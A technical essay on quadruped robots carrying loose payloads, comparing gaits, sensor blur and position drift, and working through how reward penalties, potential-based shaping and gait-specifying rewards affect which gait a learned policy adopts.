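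A fall can damage any load. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) compares five learned gaits trained under identical conditions. The trot was generally stable and had a low cost of transport. The gallop and pronk sometimes used less energy than the bound, but their results varied more between trials and they succeeded less often. The bound did better than the other gaits at high speed and on high steps. It may be the safer gait in those conditions, as pronking may be over gaps, but it probably shakes the trunk more. *A Novel Multi-Gait Strategy for Stable and Efficient Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2024) reports more body vibration in bounding and in a running trot than in its other gaits.

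### Cameras, lidar and position estimates

A camera blurs an image when it turns while the shutter is open. For objects near the middle of the picture,

blur in pixels ≈ focal length in pixels × rotation rate × exposure time

The rocking trunk described above reaches a pitch rate of 1.5 radians a second. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the blur is 600 × 1.5 × 0.01 = 9 pixels, enough to smear fine detail. Cutting the exposure to 2 milliseconds reduces the blur to about 2 pixels, but the camera collects only a fifth of the light.

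Vertical bobbing affects a camera much less than pitching does. At 0.3 m/s, it blurs an object 2 metres away by 0.9 pixels, and more distant objects by less. A pronk with little pitching might therefore suit a camera better than a bound, even though it carries a loose box poorly.

Some photographs from real robots fit this arithmetic, although they are not controlled comparisons of gaits. *OneOcc* (2025) shows panoramas from a walking quadruped in which distant objects and tree lines smear mainly vertically, and the blur grows as the gait becomes more vigorous. Because the objects are far away, rotation is a more likely cause than bobbing. *Panoramic Multimodal Semantic Occupancy Prediction for Quadruped Robots* (2026) also shows blurred panoramas and attributes the vibration to the feet striking the ground.

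Blur matters because navigation software has to recognise the same points in successive images. Corlito, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Configuration Matters*, tested several mapping programs on recordings from an ANYmal D. During one fast turn, a program matched 188 points between images from a global-shutter camera, which exposes the whole picture at once, but only 33 with a rolling-shutter camera, which reads it row by row. Over seven routes, one stereo program's mean position error was 0.33 metres with the global shutter and 10.3 metres with the rolling shutter. The cameras also differed in resolution and frame rate, so the shutter may not explain the whole gap.

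Corlito and colleagues found that adding an inertial measurement unit (IMU), a chip that measures acceleration and rotation rate, could make a stereo program less reliable. The program completed all seven routes using images alone, but failed on one route with each of the two IMUs they tested. They suspect that shocks from the robot's footsteps disrupted the calculation. With the better IMU, the mean error of a program that also used lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, fell from 0.50 to 0.11 metres. The experiments compared sensors rather than gaits, so they don't show how much a calmer gait would help.

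The best direct comparison of gaits is in *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drove a Unitree Go1 around the same square path 57 times, at target speeds from 0.2 to 1.2 m/s. They used a standard trot, a trot that added 50 milliseconds with all four feet on the ground between steps, and a "flying trot" that added 50 milliseconds with all four in the air. The flying trot had the largest drift, which is the error in the robot's estimated position divided by the distance travelled. They attribute this to harder impacts at touchdown.

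The standard trot had the lowest drift. Drift was higher when the gait included a flight phase, and also when the feet stayed on the ground for longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that longer contact gives the feet more time to roll, which causes errors in an estimate based on leg movement. They could not test every combination of speed and step timing because some made the robot unstable, so differences in speed may account for part of the result. With a standard method that uses a camera and an IMU, drift rose steadily as the robot went faster. With their own method, which adds an IMU to each foot, drift stayed at around 2 per cent until the target speed exceeded 1 m/s, when some impacts exceeded the foot sensors' limit of 150 m/s², or about 15 g.

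Rocking also distorts lidar scans, because lidar builds up each scan over time. If a full sweep takes 0.1 seconds, the same rocking as before can turn the trunk by 5.5 degrees during the sweep, which shifts a point 10 metres away by almost a metre unless the software corrects for the motion. *Robust Localization, Mapping, and Navigation for Quadruped Robots* (2025) reports that jitter from fast motion makes laser scans hard to match. *Multi-Sensor Fusion for Quadruped Robot State Estimation using Invariant Filtering and Smoothing* (2025) reports that hard footfalls may reduce the accuracy of methods that use lidar and an IMU. Neither paper gives an error for each gait.

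How much disturbance is acceptable depends on the measurement, and a trot that is good enough for mapping soft ground can be too rough for finding a thin crust. Fulcher, Caporale and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties*, measured the strength of sand with a robot's legs. In a slow crawl, three feet supported the robot while the fourth pressed into the ground for 1.25 seconds. In a trot, each foot gave only 10 to 80 milliseconds of useful contact. Both gaits distinguished firm sand from loose sand, but the trot's readings were larger and more variable, and the crawl was much better at detecting the moment a thin crust broke. The crawl took 20 seconds per stride, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gait from that of speed. In later field work, *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) used the trot for its speed, despite its slightly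 lower accuracy.

### What a test should record

A test that reports only speed, energy use and falls can miss all of these problems. The following measurements would catch most of them.

| Measurement | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Peak trunk acceleration, horizontal and vertical | Shocks that can start a slide, tip a box or overload a mount |
| Root-mean-square trunk acceleration | The general level of shaking over the whole run |
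| Pitch and roll rates, peak and root-mean-square | Camera blur, distorted lidar scans and extra motion away from the trunk's centre |
| Load displacement relative to the trunk | Slow creep, before the robot drops anything |
| Drop rate | The share of runs in which the robot loses its load |
| Cost of transport | The energy price of a gentler gait |

The root-mean-square value, which is the square root of the average squared reading, can hide a single shock. If a robot shakes at 2 m/s² for a second, except for one 10-millisecond jolt at 20 m/s², the root-mean-square value rises only to 2.8 m/s². The jolt is almost six times the sliding limit for a friction coefficient of 0.35, yet a sensor that takes 50 readings a second could miss it.

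An accelerometer on the board, next to the load, gives the most useful reading for an unsecured payload. It senses tilt and vertical motion as well as horizontal acceleration, and it reads zero in free fall. Dividing its reading along the board by its reading perpendicular to the board gives the friction coefficient needed to hold the load in place at that moment. If the result exceeds the actual coefficient, the load starts to slide. An engineer can measure this without putting anything breakable on the robot.

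Measuring a drop rate takes many runs, because a robot that drops nothing in 20 attempts could still have a true drop rate of up to 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Dropping the load early can also reduce the measured energy use, so the comparison between two gaits is fair only if both cover the same route at the same speed and only completed deliveries count. For a sensor, the test should also record sensor performance, such as matched image points or position drift, because trunk motion is only an indirect sign of it.

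Published "payload" studies often address a narrower question than whether a gait is safe for the load. In his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Learning-based Co-design for Bio-inspired Quadrupeds*, Boekel (2024) looked for leg lengths and knee springs that would reduce the energy use of a 6.5 kg robot. He trained one policy to walk with many leg designs, then used a search program to pick the design with the lowest cost of transport for each of two tasks. For "inspection", the robot alternated between walking at 0.5 m/s and standing still. For "payload transport", it carried 2 kg while following commands to move in various directions.

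On the real robot, the optimised legs reduced the cost of transport by 18.6 per cent in the inspection task and 35.7 per cent in the payload task (from 218 to 140 joules per metre), compared with medium-length legs without springs. Boekel does not divide the cost by weight, and includes the power used by the onboard electronics. Part of the gain came from covering more ground. Under the same two minutes of commands, the robot with the optimised legs used 17 per cent less energy and travelled 28 per cent further. In the inspection task, it covered 33.5 metres when the commands called for 30.

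"Payload task" here means carrying a mass using little energy. The policy's training reward penalised vertical speed, rolling, pitching and tilt, which may have steadied the load. But Boekel searched for the best legs using only the cost of transport, and he neither states how he attached the 2 kg nor measures whether it moved. The 35.7 per cent saving would therefore have counted even if the payload had slid back and forth on the trunk throughout the test. Similarly, in the inspection task the robot stopped as if to take measurements, but the thesis does not assess any.

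## Which penalties on trunk motion discourage a bouncing gait?

To steady a robot, designers usually add trunk-motion penalties, which reduce the reward when the trunk bobs, rocks or tilts. Whether a bouncing gait still earns the highest reward depends on what each penalty measures and how heavily it is weighted relative to energy use.

Rewards across the field repeatedly use a weight of −2 on squared vertical speed and −0.05 on the squared rates of roll and pitch. Affonso and colleagues use both weights, as do *Visual CPG-RL* (2022), which trains a quadruped to cross uneven ground using vision, *SayTap* (2023), which turns written instructions into patterns of footfalls, and *CARO* (2026), which trains a robust walking policy. This agreement is weaker evidence for the weights than it looks, because one set has probably spread by copying. *SayTap* took its reward from the code that Rudin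 and colleagues published, and the other papers' reward tables share several more of the same numbers.

| Term | Formula | Published weights | What it suppresses | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | v_z² | −2 to −3 | High, slow hops | Low, quick hops |
| Roll and pitch rate | ω_x² + ω_y² | −0.05 to −0.16 | Fast rocking | A level pronk, a steady lean |
| Tilt | g_x² + g_y² | −0.2 to −5 | Leaning, deep pitching | Fast, shallow rocking |
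| Trunk height | (h − target height)² | −1 | Crouching | Bobbing by a few centimetres |
| Foot force | sum of F² over the feet | −0.00002 | Hard landings | Hops with soft landings |
| Action rate | squared change in commands | −0.01 to −0.1 | Jittery legs | Any gait with smooth leg motion |
| Flight | 1 when too few feet touch the ground | −10 | Depends on the number of feet required | Rocking or bobbing with enough feet down |

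In the tilt formula, g_x and g_y are the components of a unit gravity vector along the trunk's length and width. Their squares add up to sin² of the tilt angle, which is zero when the trunk is level.

### Bobbing, rocking and leaning

The vertical-speed term is the most direct penalty on a pronk, but it depends more on the size of the hops than on the share of time spent in the air. If a robot pronks five times a second and is airborne for half of each cycle, each flight lasts 0.1 seconds, so the trunk leaves the ground at 0.49 m/s and rises 1.2 cm. With a constant ground force during stance, the root-mean-square vertical speed is 0.28 m/s, and a weight of 2 on the squared speed subtracts an average of 0.16 from the reward per step. At ten pronks a second, each flight lasts half as long and the penalty falls to 0.04. An unsecured box is weightless for half the time in both cases. A policy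 can therefore avoid most of this penalty with quicker, lower hops, unless the terms on energy and jerky commands outweigh the gain.

The rate term mainly penalizes fast rocking, and the tilt term mainly penalizes leaning. The rocking described earlier, 2.7 degrees each way five times a second, almost lifts a box placed 20 cm in front of the trunk's centre. The rate term subtracts about 0.055 for it at the usual weight of 0.05. The tilt term subtracts only 0.003, even at Affonso and colleagues' weight of 2.5, because the angle is small. For a steady lean of 10 degrees, the tilt term subtracts 0.075 and the rate term subtracts nothing. Neither term penalizes a pronk in which the trunk stays level.

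A penalty of 0.055 is small beside the 1.5 that Affonso and colleagues' robot earns for following its speed command perfectly. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) used a much stronger version for a Unitree Go1, with unsquared rates and a weight of −2. The same rocking would incur a penalty of about 1.9 per step, while perfect speed tracking earns 5. Squaring penalizes large motions disproportionately more than small ones, so it suits a designer who fears one violent swing more than constant trembling, but a camera may need the unsquared form.

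A designer can also leave small angles unpenalized. *Efficient Learning of Control Policies for Robust Quadruped Bounding* (2020) limits pitch only beyond 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees. This is sensible for a robot meant to bound, but it would do little to keep a loose box in place. At 17 degrees, the box needs a friction coefficient of 0.31 just to resist gravity, which leaves almost no margin below the 0.35 assumed earlier.

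*MPC-Injection* (2026) combines several of these terms for a quadruped that trots to a schedule. Its weights are −0.16 on roll and pitch rates (about three times the usual value), −2 on squared pitch, and −0.014 on the trunk's squared angular momentum. It also rewards the scheduled trot, so its results cannot isolate the effect of the trunk terms.

### Height, impacts and jerky commands

At published weights, a penalty on trunk height does almost nothing to discourage bobbing. *CARO* subtracts (h − 0.36)², with h in metres. If the trunk bobs by 2 cm either side of 0.36 m, the average penalty is 0.0002 per step. A 10 cm crouch is penalized by only 0.01. These deviations are tiny when squared in metres, so the weight has to be in the hundreds or thousands for this term to matter next to the others.

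The designer also has to choose what to measure trunk height from. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) trains a quadruped on a bridge that moves up and down, and defines trunk height differently for each style of training. A trunk that stays at a fixed height above the moving bridge shakes its load along with the bridge. For a payload, height above fixed ground would be the better reference, though a walking robot can't easily measure it.

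Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added a penalty on squared foot force to soften contact and reduce the risk of damage to the robot. If all four feet land with 300 newtons each, the penalty subtracts 7.2 from the reward in that time step, more than the robot can gain by following its speed command. But if the landing is soft, the penalty is nearly the same for a pronk and a trot. For a 15 kg robot whose feet each spend half the stride on the ground, with constant force during contact, the penalty averages about 0.22 per time step in both gaits, because the mean force on each leg is the same.

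The action-rate term compares each command with the one before it, so it discourages rapid twitching and limits how quickly a robot can hop. It does not otherwise affect trunk motion, because a trot and a pronk can use the same leg movements with different timing between legs, which gives the same sum of squared changes. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave command smoothness and joint positions higher weights than other work had and report better performance at high speed, but they do not report how the higher weights affected trunk motion.

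A common reward for lifting the feet can work against all of these penalties by encouraging flight. Affonso and colleagues' reward table includes 0.25 for each foot in the air. If a robot keeps each foot down for 40 per cent of the stride instead of 60, the average number of feet in the air rises from 1.6 to 2.4, which adds 0.2 to the reward per step. At that duty factor of 0.4, a pronk has all four feet off the ground for 60 per cent of the stride, and a symmetrical trot for 20 per cent.

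### Penalising flight itself

A flight penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever too few feet touch the ground. The number of feet required matters more than the penalty's weight. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, trained Boston Dynamics' Spot to walk while using its arm, and sometimes a leg, to handle objects. Their reward subtracts 10 when fewer than three feet are on the ground.

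This definition penalises a trot more than a pronk. Suppose each foot is on the ground for 60 per cent of the stride. A trotting robot has all four feet down for 20 per cent of the stride and two down for the rest, so it incurs the penalty for 80 per cent of the stride, an average of 8 per time step. A pronking robot has four feet down or none, so it incurs the penalty for only 40 per cent of the stride, an average of 4. The rule suits a robot that stands on three legs and pushes a drawer shut with the fourth. For a robot that should trot with a parcel, the penalty should apply only when no foot is down. The trot would then incur no penalty, and the pronk would still incur an average of 4.

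Counting the feet on the ground also doesn't fully capture how the trunk moves. A bound with overlapping contacts always has a foot on the ground, so the corrected penalty would not apply however much the trunk pitched. A robot could also keep one foot brushing the floor while its trunk drops almost freely. A flight penalty therefore needs a second term on vertical motion, preferably on downward acceleration, which removes the friction under a box.

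### How large must the weight be?

These penalties compete with an energy term. Suppose a robot can trot or bounce at the same speed, so both gaits get the same speed score, and the energy weight is 0.01 per watt.

| | Trot | Bounce |
|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 60 W | 50 W |
| Energy penalty per step | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Root-mean-square vertical speed | 0.05 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Vertical speed squared | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
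| Root-mean-square pitch rate | 0.3 rad/s | 1.5 rad/s |
| Pitch rate squared | 0.09 | 2.25 |

Without trunk penalties, the bounce leads by 0.1 per step. A single trunk penalty reverses the order when

weight > energy lead ÷ difference between the squared motions

The threshold is 0.1 ÷ 0.2475, or about 0.40, for vertical speed and 0.1 ÷ 2.16, or about 0.046, for pitch rate. Doubling the energy weight to save battery raises the bouncing gait's advantage to 0.2 and doubles both thresholds, to 0.81 and 0.093.

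The usual weights both exceed the original thresholds, but by very different margins. A vertical weight of 2 reduces the bounce's lead by 0.495, almost five times what is needed. A pitch weight of 0.05 reduces it by 0.108, which is barely enough on its own and falls short if the bounce saves one more watt. Together they reduce it by 0.603, so the trot scores higher until the energy weight reaches about 0.06 per watt. Fu and colleagues used an energy weight of 0.04 without any of these trunk terms, and their robot learned to bounce.

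These thresholds apply to two fixed motions, and training can produce others. The robot might keep bouncing but halve its vertical speed to 0.25 m/s. If this calmer bounce saved the same 10 watts, the vertical threshold would rise from 0.40 to 1.67. The robot might also switch to a level pronk. The pitch-rate penalty would then be larger for the trot than for the pronk, so raising its weight would only increase the pronk's lead in reward. A designer who tunes the weights against one bad gait should therefore retrain and measure the new gait, which may avoid the penalty in another way.

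### What robots learned under these penalties

In *Learning fast and agile quadrupedal locomotion over complex terrain*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a Unitree A1 with penalty weights of 3 on squared vertical speed, 0.05 on squared roll and pitch rates, and 1 on unsquared tilt. The reward did not specify a gait, and the robot learned only to trot, even though it received commands of up to 2 m/s in training and reached 3.6 m/s on artificial turf. The team lists the lack of other gaits as a limitation, but it may be an advantage for carrying parcels.

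Fu and colleagues' bouncing robot was also an A1, and it bounced at only 1.5 m/s. The contrast fits the idea that trunk penalties keep a fast robot trotting, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. Chang and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds, and Fu and colleagues' robot also trotted at high speed when trained that way. Chang and colleagues also gave their robot a weaker incentive to save energy. They penalised torque instead of power, at a weight of 0.0005, so twelve joints holding 5 newton-metres each would reduce the reward by only 0.03 per step, and a more efficient gait would add little reward. The missing experiment is to train the same policy with and without the trunk terms, changing nothing else.

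*SayTap* includes the two usual trunk penalties in its reward to keep the body stable, but switches both off when the robot is supposed to bound, presumably because its designers expected them to interfere. This is a design choice rather than a measurement, so it doesn't show that the same penalties would prevent a bound if the reward didn't specify a gait.

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that penalties on trunk motion and flight can fail to prevent bouncing. Their reward subtracts 120 times the squared error in roll, pitch and height, as well as the flight penalty. It also has a term that compares the timing of the feet and favours a trot. When they removed only the timing term, the robot bounced on four legs and on three, and it kept falling when they asked it to trace shapes with its arm and a raised leg.

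This is probably because bobbing by 2 cm each way incurs a penalty of only 0.024 per step, despite the weight of 120, while following the speed command earns up to 7. The flight penalty, as defined in the paper, also favours a pronk over a trot. The paper's table has no separate term for squared vertical speed, so the experiment does not test the penalty that would act most directly on a hop. It does show that a robot can still learn to bounce when the reward puts seemingly large weights on trunk motion.

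Uneven ground adds a further difficulty because the trunk has to rise and fall with it. *Visual CPG-RL*, whose reward also penalises motor power, notes that its robot cannot satisfy every velocity term at all times on such ground. It gives forward speed a weight of 3, four times the weight on sideways speed, so that the policy sacrifices the other terms first, including those for vertical speed and rocking. This helps a robot cross rough ground, but it gives up trunk steadiness where a load may need it most.

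### Why a hint cannot change the best gait

Since a penalty alters what the robot is trying to maximise, a designer might prefer to add something milder, a hint that guides learning towards a trot without changing the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is possible. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, where the state describes the robot's position and motion at one moment. Φ is called a potential. Each time the robot moves from state s to the next state s′, add

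F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This addition leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is.

The proof takes one line of cancellation. Discount each addition in the usual way and sum them from the start:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the last remaining term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

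Suppose the potential is Φ = −2v_z², which looks like the ordinary vertical-speed penalty, and γ = 0.99. A robot at rest jumps to a vertical speed of 0.5 m/s in one step and returns to zero in the next. The first step adds 0.99 × (−0.5) − 0 = −0.495. The second adds 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.495. The two terms cancel, so the bounce incurs no net penalty. The ordinary penalty can discourage a bounce because it subtracts 2v_z² at every step and no later step cancels the loss.

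If the bounce earns the highest return under the original reward, no potential can make a trot earn more. The designer has to change the objective and accept that the robot will do worse under the old one, which in the invented example means using ten more watts. A potential can still help when the trot already earns more but PPO has failed to find it, because it changes the rewards the robot receives along the way and can speed up learning.

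Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any addition that lacks this form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such an addition does not always change it. In the invented example, a vertical penalty with a weight of 0.2 lacks this form, but bouncing is still the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. Because adding a penalty does not guarantee a different gait, designers need to calculate or measure its effect.

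If the simulator ends an attempt after a fall, no later term cancels the last potential, so the robot may gain reward by falling in a state with a high Φ. Setting Φ to zero at the end of every attempt removes this incentive.

### When the penalties are too strong

If a small penalty on trunk motion fails to stop the bounce, increasing it can make the robot hardly move at all, since that also reduces trunk motion. In Affonso and colleagues' formula, a robot that stands still when the command is 0.3 m/s still earns 1.37 of the 1.5 available for forward speed, because the speed error is small. Walking adds at most 0.13. With the usual weight of 2 on vertical motion, bobbing at 0.1 m/s subtracts 0.02, so walking can still earn more than standing still. With a weight of 20, bobbing subtracts 0.2, and standing still earns more. At a command of 1 m/s, walking adds 0.95, so the same robot would walk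 at fast commands but stand still at slow ones.

Shuffling is a less obvious result. A robot that barely lifts its feet can keep its trunk level and follow the command, at least on a smooth simulated floor, but it would trip on a doorstep. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave large weights to foot clearance and time in the air to make the robot lift its feet properly, and penalised foot slip. *Around the World* (2026) also uses a slip penalty, of −1.5, on a 270-gram quadruped with continuously rotating legs. These terms prevent dragging, but rewarding time in the air has the drawback described above.

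If the penalties on trunk motion are too large, a robot can learn to fall because ending the attempt stops the losses. Suppose walking earns an average of −0.2 per step. Over a 20-second attempt at 50 steps a second, with γ = 0.99, the discounted return is −20. If the robot falls after half a second and the attempt ends, the return is −4.4, so falling is the better policy.

A survival bonus fixes this if it is large enough to make the average reward positive. *Around the World* adds a bonus of 0.2 per step that depends on contact, so it may also discourage flight slightly. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) includes staying alive among its aims, which means keeping the trunk, hips and thighs off the ground. Its three main positive terms can total up to 22 per step, against weights of −2 on roll and pitch rates and −3 on tilt, which leaves a wide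 margin. A constant bonus does not affect the choice between two gaits that both last the whole attempt, so it won't bring the bounce back. It also won't get a motionless robot to walk, since standing still earns the same bonus.

A narrower speed score discourages standing still more directly. *Around the World* uses exp(−error² ÷ 0.005), so an error of 0.3 m/s scores practically nothing, while an error of 0.05 m/s scores 61 per cent of the maximum. But an untrained robot makes large errors, so its score barely rises as it improves.

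### Ramps, clipping and multiplication

Designers also change when or how the penalties apply. Zhu and colleagues started their regularising terms at zero and increased them steadily over the first 10,000 training steps to speed up learning. This schedule, often called a penalty curriculum, lets the robot learn to move before the penalties become large. Zhu and colleagues did not compare it with training at full weights from the start, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

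A ramp does not change the final objective, so if standing still is the best policy at the final weights, the robot may learn to walk and then gradually stop. A ramp on the trunk terms could also teach the wrong gait first. In the invented example, if the vertical weight rises from 0 to 2 over 10,000 steps, bouncing earns more reward for about the first 2,000. The policy may have learned to bounce by then, and PPO changes it only a little at a time. It seems safer to ramp the terms on torque and jerky commands and apply the full vertical-speed penalty from the start, but none of these teams tested that.

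Another remedy is to clip each step's total reward at zero, so that any negative total becomes 0. The robot then gains nothing by falling early, because no step can lower its return. But clipping also treats all negative totals the same, however bad the step, which is a problem for payloads. For example, a bouncing robot might earn 1 on nine steps out of ten and −7 on the tenth, when it lands hard enough to throw off a box. Its average is 0.2, well below that of a smooth robot that earns 0.8 on every step. With clipping, the hard landing counts as 0 and the bouncing robot's average rises to 0.9, above the smooth robot's.

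A multiplicative reward avoids negative totals without a cut-off:

reward = task score × exp(−sum of penalties)

Multiplying the task score by exp(−penalty) ranks two steady gaits with the same task score in the same order as simple subtraction, so the thresholds in the invented example do not change. It reduces the incentive to fall, because every step now earns a positive reward. However, the robot can still earn more by standing still than by walking. In the earlier case with a command of 0.3 m/s, walking with a penalty of 0.2 earns 1.5 × exp(−0.2) = 1.23, while standing earns 1.37.

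There is little evidence for either remedy. *MPC-Injection* clips its footfall reward at zero, and Dowdy and Chagas Vaz multiply several factors within theirs, but in both papers this affects only one term of the total reward. Neither paper compares its version with a plain sum. The case for clipping or multiplying the whole reward therefore rests on the arithmetic, which also shows that clipping can protect the gait a designer wants to remove.

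### A height reward that replaced hopping with hovering

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Agile and Energy-Efficient Locomotion*, ran into the opposite problem: they wanted a robot to hop, and a reward on its height made it stop. Their machine is a 99-gram quadcopter with one springy leg, which they tested only in simulation. It can bounce along on the leg or fly with its propellers. One version of the reward scored the height z at every step:

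height score = w × exp(−λ × |z − target height|)

The policy learned to hover at the target height and fly forward without touching the ground.

With the weight of 6 and λ of 10 that the paper lists for its main reward, a robot hovering at the target height of 0.4 metres earns 6 per step. A robot that hops to that height is below it for most of each hop, so it would earn only about half as much while in the air. Chen and colleagues report a mean power of 18.59 watts for a policy that flew continuously and 3.32 watts for their hopping policy. At their penalty of 0.1 per wasted watt, hopping would save at most about 1.5 per step, which is less than the roughly 3 it would lose on height.

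Their solution was to score a combination of height and vertical speed:

specific energy = z + v_z² ÷ (2g)

This is the height the robot would reach if it coasted upwards from its current speed. In free flight this value stays constant because the robot loses speed as it gains height, and the reverse as it falls, so a hopping robot can earn the full score while rising and falling. With this term the robot hopped at up to 2 m/s and used 82 per cent less power than when it flew, although its peak height was off by about 5 cm.

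Chen and colleagues attribute the hop to the specific-energy term, but a robot that hovers at exactly the target height also earns the full score. The term removes the penalty on hopping but does not favour hopping over hovering. The robot probably hops because of two other terms, one that rewards upward thrust while it is rising and one that penalises wasted electrical power. Without the power penalty, mean power was 12.7 watts.

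A quadruped can't hover, so it would have to keep its trunk at a constant height some other way, such as by taking short steps on bent legs. The designer of a parcel-carrying robot may want that gait. But a policy may use much more energy to satisfy a strict height term. The quadcopter used more than five times the power of hopping, and the parcel's owner would have to decide whether a level ride was worth the extra energy.

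## Can the reward ask for a particular gait?

A designer can reward a gait that is known to keep the trunk fairly steady, instead of penalising each kind of bad trunk motion. A trot is the obvious candidate for a robot with a load. Bellegarda and colleagues suggested trotting for fragile loads at low speed, and Zhu and colleagues' robot began to bounce when they removed the reward term that favoured a trot. Most ways of writing a gait into a reward control the feet more closely than the trunk.

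### A clock for each foot

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, trained one policy for the Unitree Go1 that trots, paces, bounds or pronks on command. Each foot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1 once per stride. The foot should be on the ground for the first half of the cycle and in the air for the second. In a trot, the clocks of one diagonal pair run half a cycle behind those of the other pair. In a pronk, all four run together. The policy receives the clock readings, along with commands for step frequency, trunk height, trunk pitch and foot height.

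Two penalties make the feet follow the clocks. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, who reuse the design, write them for each foot as

swing penalty = (1 − C) × [1 − exp(−force² ÷ σ_F)]

stance penalty = C × [1 − exp(−speed² ÷ σ_v)]

C is 1 when the clock puts the foot on the ground and 0 when it puts the foot in the air, with a smooth change between the two. The constants σ_F and σ_v set how quickly each penalty grows. A foot that presses on the ground during its swing incurs the first penalty, and a foot that slides during its stance incurs the second. (Margolis and Agrawal's table omits the "1 −" inside the brackets. With their negative weights, that would penalise correct timing, so it is presumably a misprint.)

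These penalties far outweigh the trunk terms in the same reward. A foot that fully breaks the schedule incurs a penalty of 0.08, the same amount the vertical-speed term would subtract at 14 m/s. The gait therefore depends almost entirely on the clock settings. An operator can turn a trot into a pronk by changing one offset from half a cycle to zero. At three strides a second, that pronk would rise about 3.4 cm and leave an unsecured box weightless for half of every stride.

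The clock doesn't strictly rule out flight in a trot either. The stance penalty depends on the foot's speed over the ground, so a foot hovering just above its landing spot could avoid the penalty.

Margolis and Agrawal compared the gaits with a "gait-free" policy trained in the same way but without the gait terms. The table gives simulated mechanical power in watts, counting only joints that deliver power, not those that brake.

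| Gait | Standing | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 9 | 24 | 53 | 98 |
| Pace | 13 | 25 | 55 | 99 |
| Pronk | 32 | 43 | 68 | 112 |
| Bound | 22 | 39 | 78 | 127 |
| Gait-free | 17 | 35 | 64 | 102 |

The trot used 31 per cent less power than the gait-free policy at 1 m/s and 17 per cent less at 2 m/s. At 3 m/s the difference was within the spread of the results. So prescribing a steadier gait need not increase energy use. However, the gait-free policy's reward penalised torque and joint speed separately and had no term for power, so a gait-free policy trained to save power might have used less than the trot.

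Prescribing a gait made the robot slightly worse at following commands. On flat ground, the robot earned 92 per cent of the possible reward for linear speed and 70 per cent for turning with a prescribed trot, compared with 94 and 76 per cent under a policy with no prescribed gait. The loss was largest when the robot had to run and turn fast at the same time.

In one experiment, an operator drove the real Go1 to a delivery point with a ball on its back, keeping the trunk level, and then pitched the trunk backwards to tip the ball off. This shows that trunk pitch is a useful command for a delivery robot. But this was a single demonstration with no drop rate or comparison between gaits, so it does not show that the trot protected the ball.

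### Rewarding footfalls in order

A reward machine specifies the order of the footfalls and leaves their exact timing to the policy. It is a small state machine that records which step of the gait the robot completed last. The policy needs this record because a single reading of the joints and feet may not show which pair of legs should move next.

DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, used reward machines to teach a Unitree A1 six gaits. The reward machine for the trot has two states. In one, it waits until the front-right and back-left feet are in the air while the other two are on the ground. It then switches to the other state and waits for the opposite pair. At each switch, it multiplies that time step's ordinary reward by 1,000. The robot could collect more bonuses by stepping faster, so the designers set a minimum wait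 of 6 to 12 time steps between switches. At the shortest wait, a full trot stride takes 0.24 seconds.

The ordinary reward includes the usual penalties on vertical speed and on roll and pitch rates, but the bonus makes them count almost entirely at the moment of the switch. With a wait of six steps, the step at the switch counts 1,000 times and the other five count once each, so that one step provides about 99.5 per cent of the reward. A policy could avoid nearly all of the vertical-speed penalty by switching at the top or bottom of each bob, when the trunk has no vertical speed. The machine also doesn't check what happens between switches, so all four feet could leave the ground. These conclusions come from the formula. DeFazio and colleagues' plots of foot contacts show the expected sequence for each gait, but the team did not measure trunk motion.

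In their comparison, the trot used the least energy on flat simulated ground, at 2,165 units per metre, against 2,999 for the pace and 4,658 for the bound. The paper gives no unit, but dividing by the 50 control steps in a second gives 43 for the trot, close to the 41 joules per metre that Fu and colleagues found for their trot. The paper also reports "stability", measured as the number of falls in 20,000 seconds. The robot never fell on flat ground with any of the three gaits, but a count of falls doesn't measure what happens to a load.

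### Rules with a margin

A reward machine detects only whether the robot has reached a pose. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements over time, can also measure how close the robot comes to meeting or breaking a rule. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) applies temporal logic to quadruped gaits.

Suppose a rule requires both feet of at least one diagonal pair to press on the ground with more than 20 newtons throughout the last half-second. To score each moment, a program finds the smaller foot force in each pair, takes the larger of those two values, and subtracts 20. The lowest result over the half-second is the final score. If the selected force never drops below 35 newtons in a steady trot, the score is at least +15. A single instant with all feet off the ground lowers it to −20. Adding this score to the reward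 at every time step can give the policy feedback long before it has learned a complete trot.

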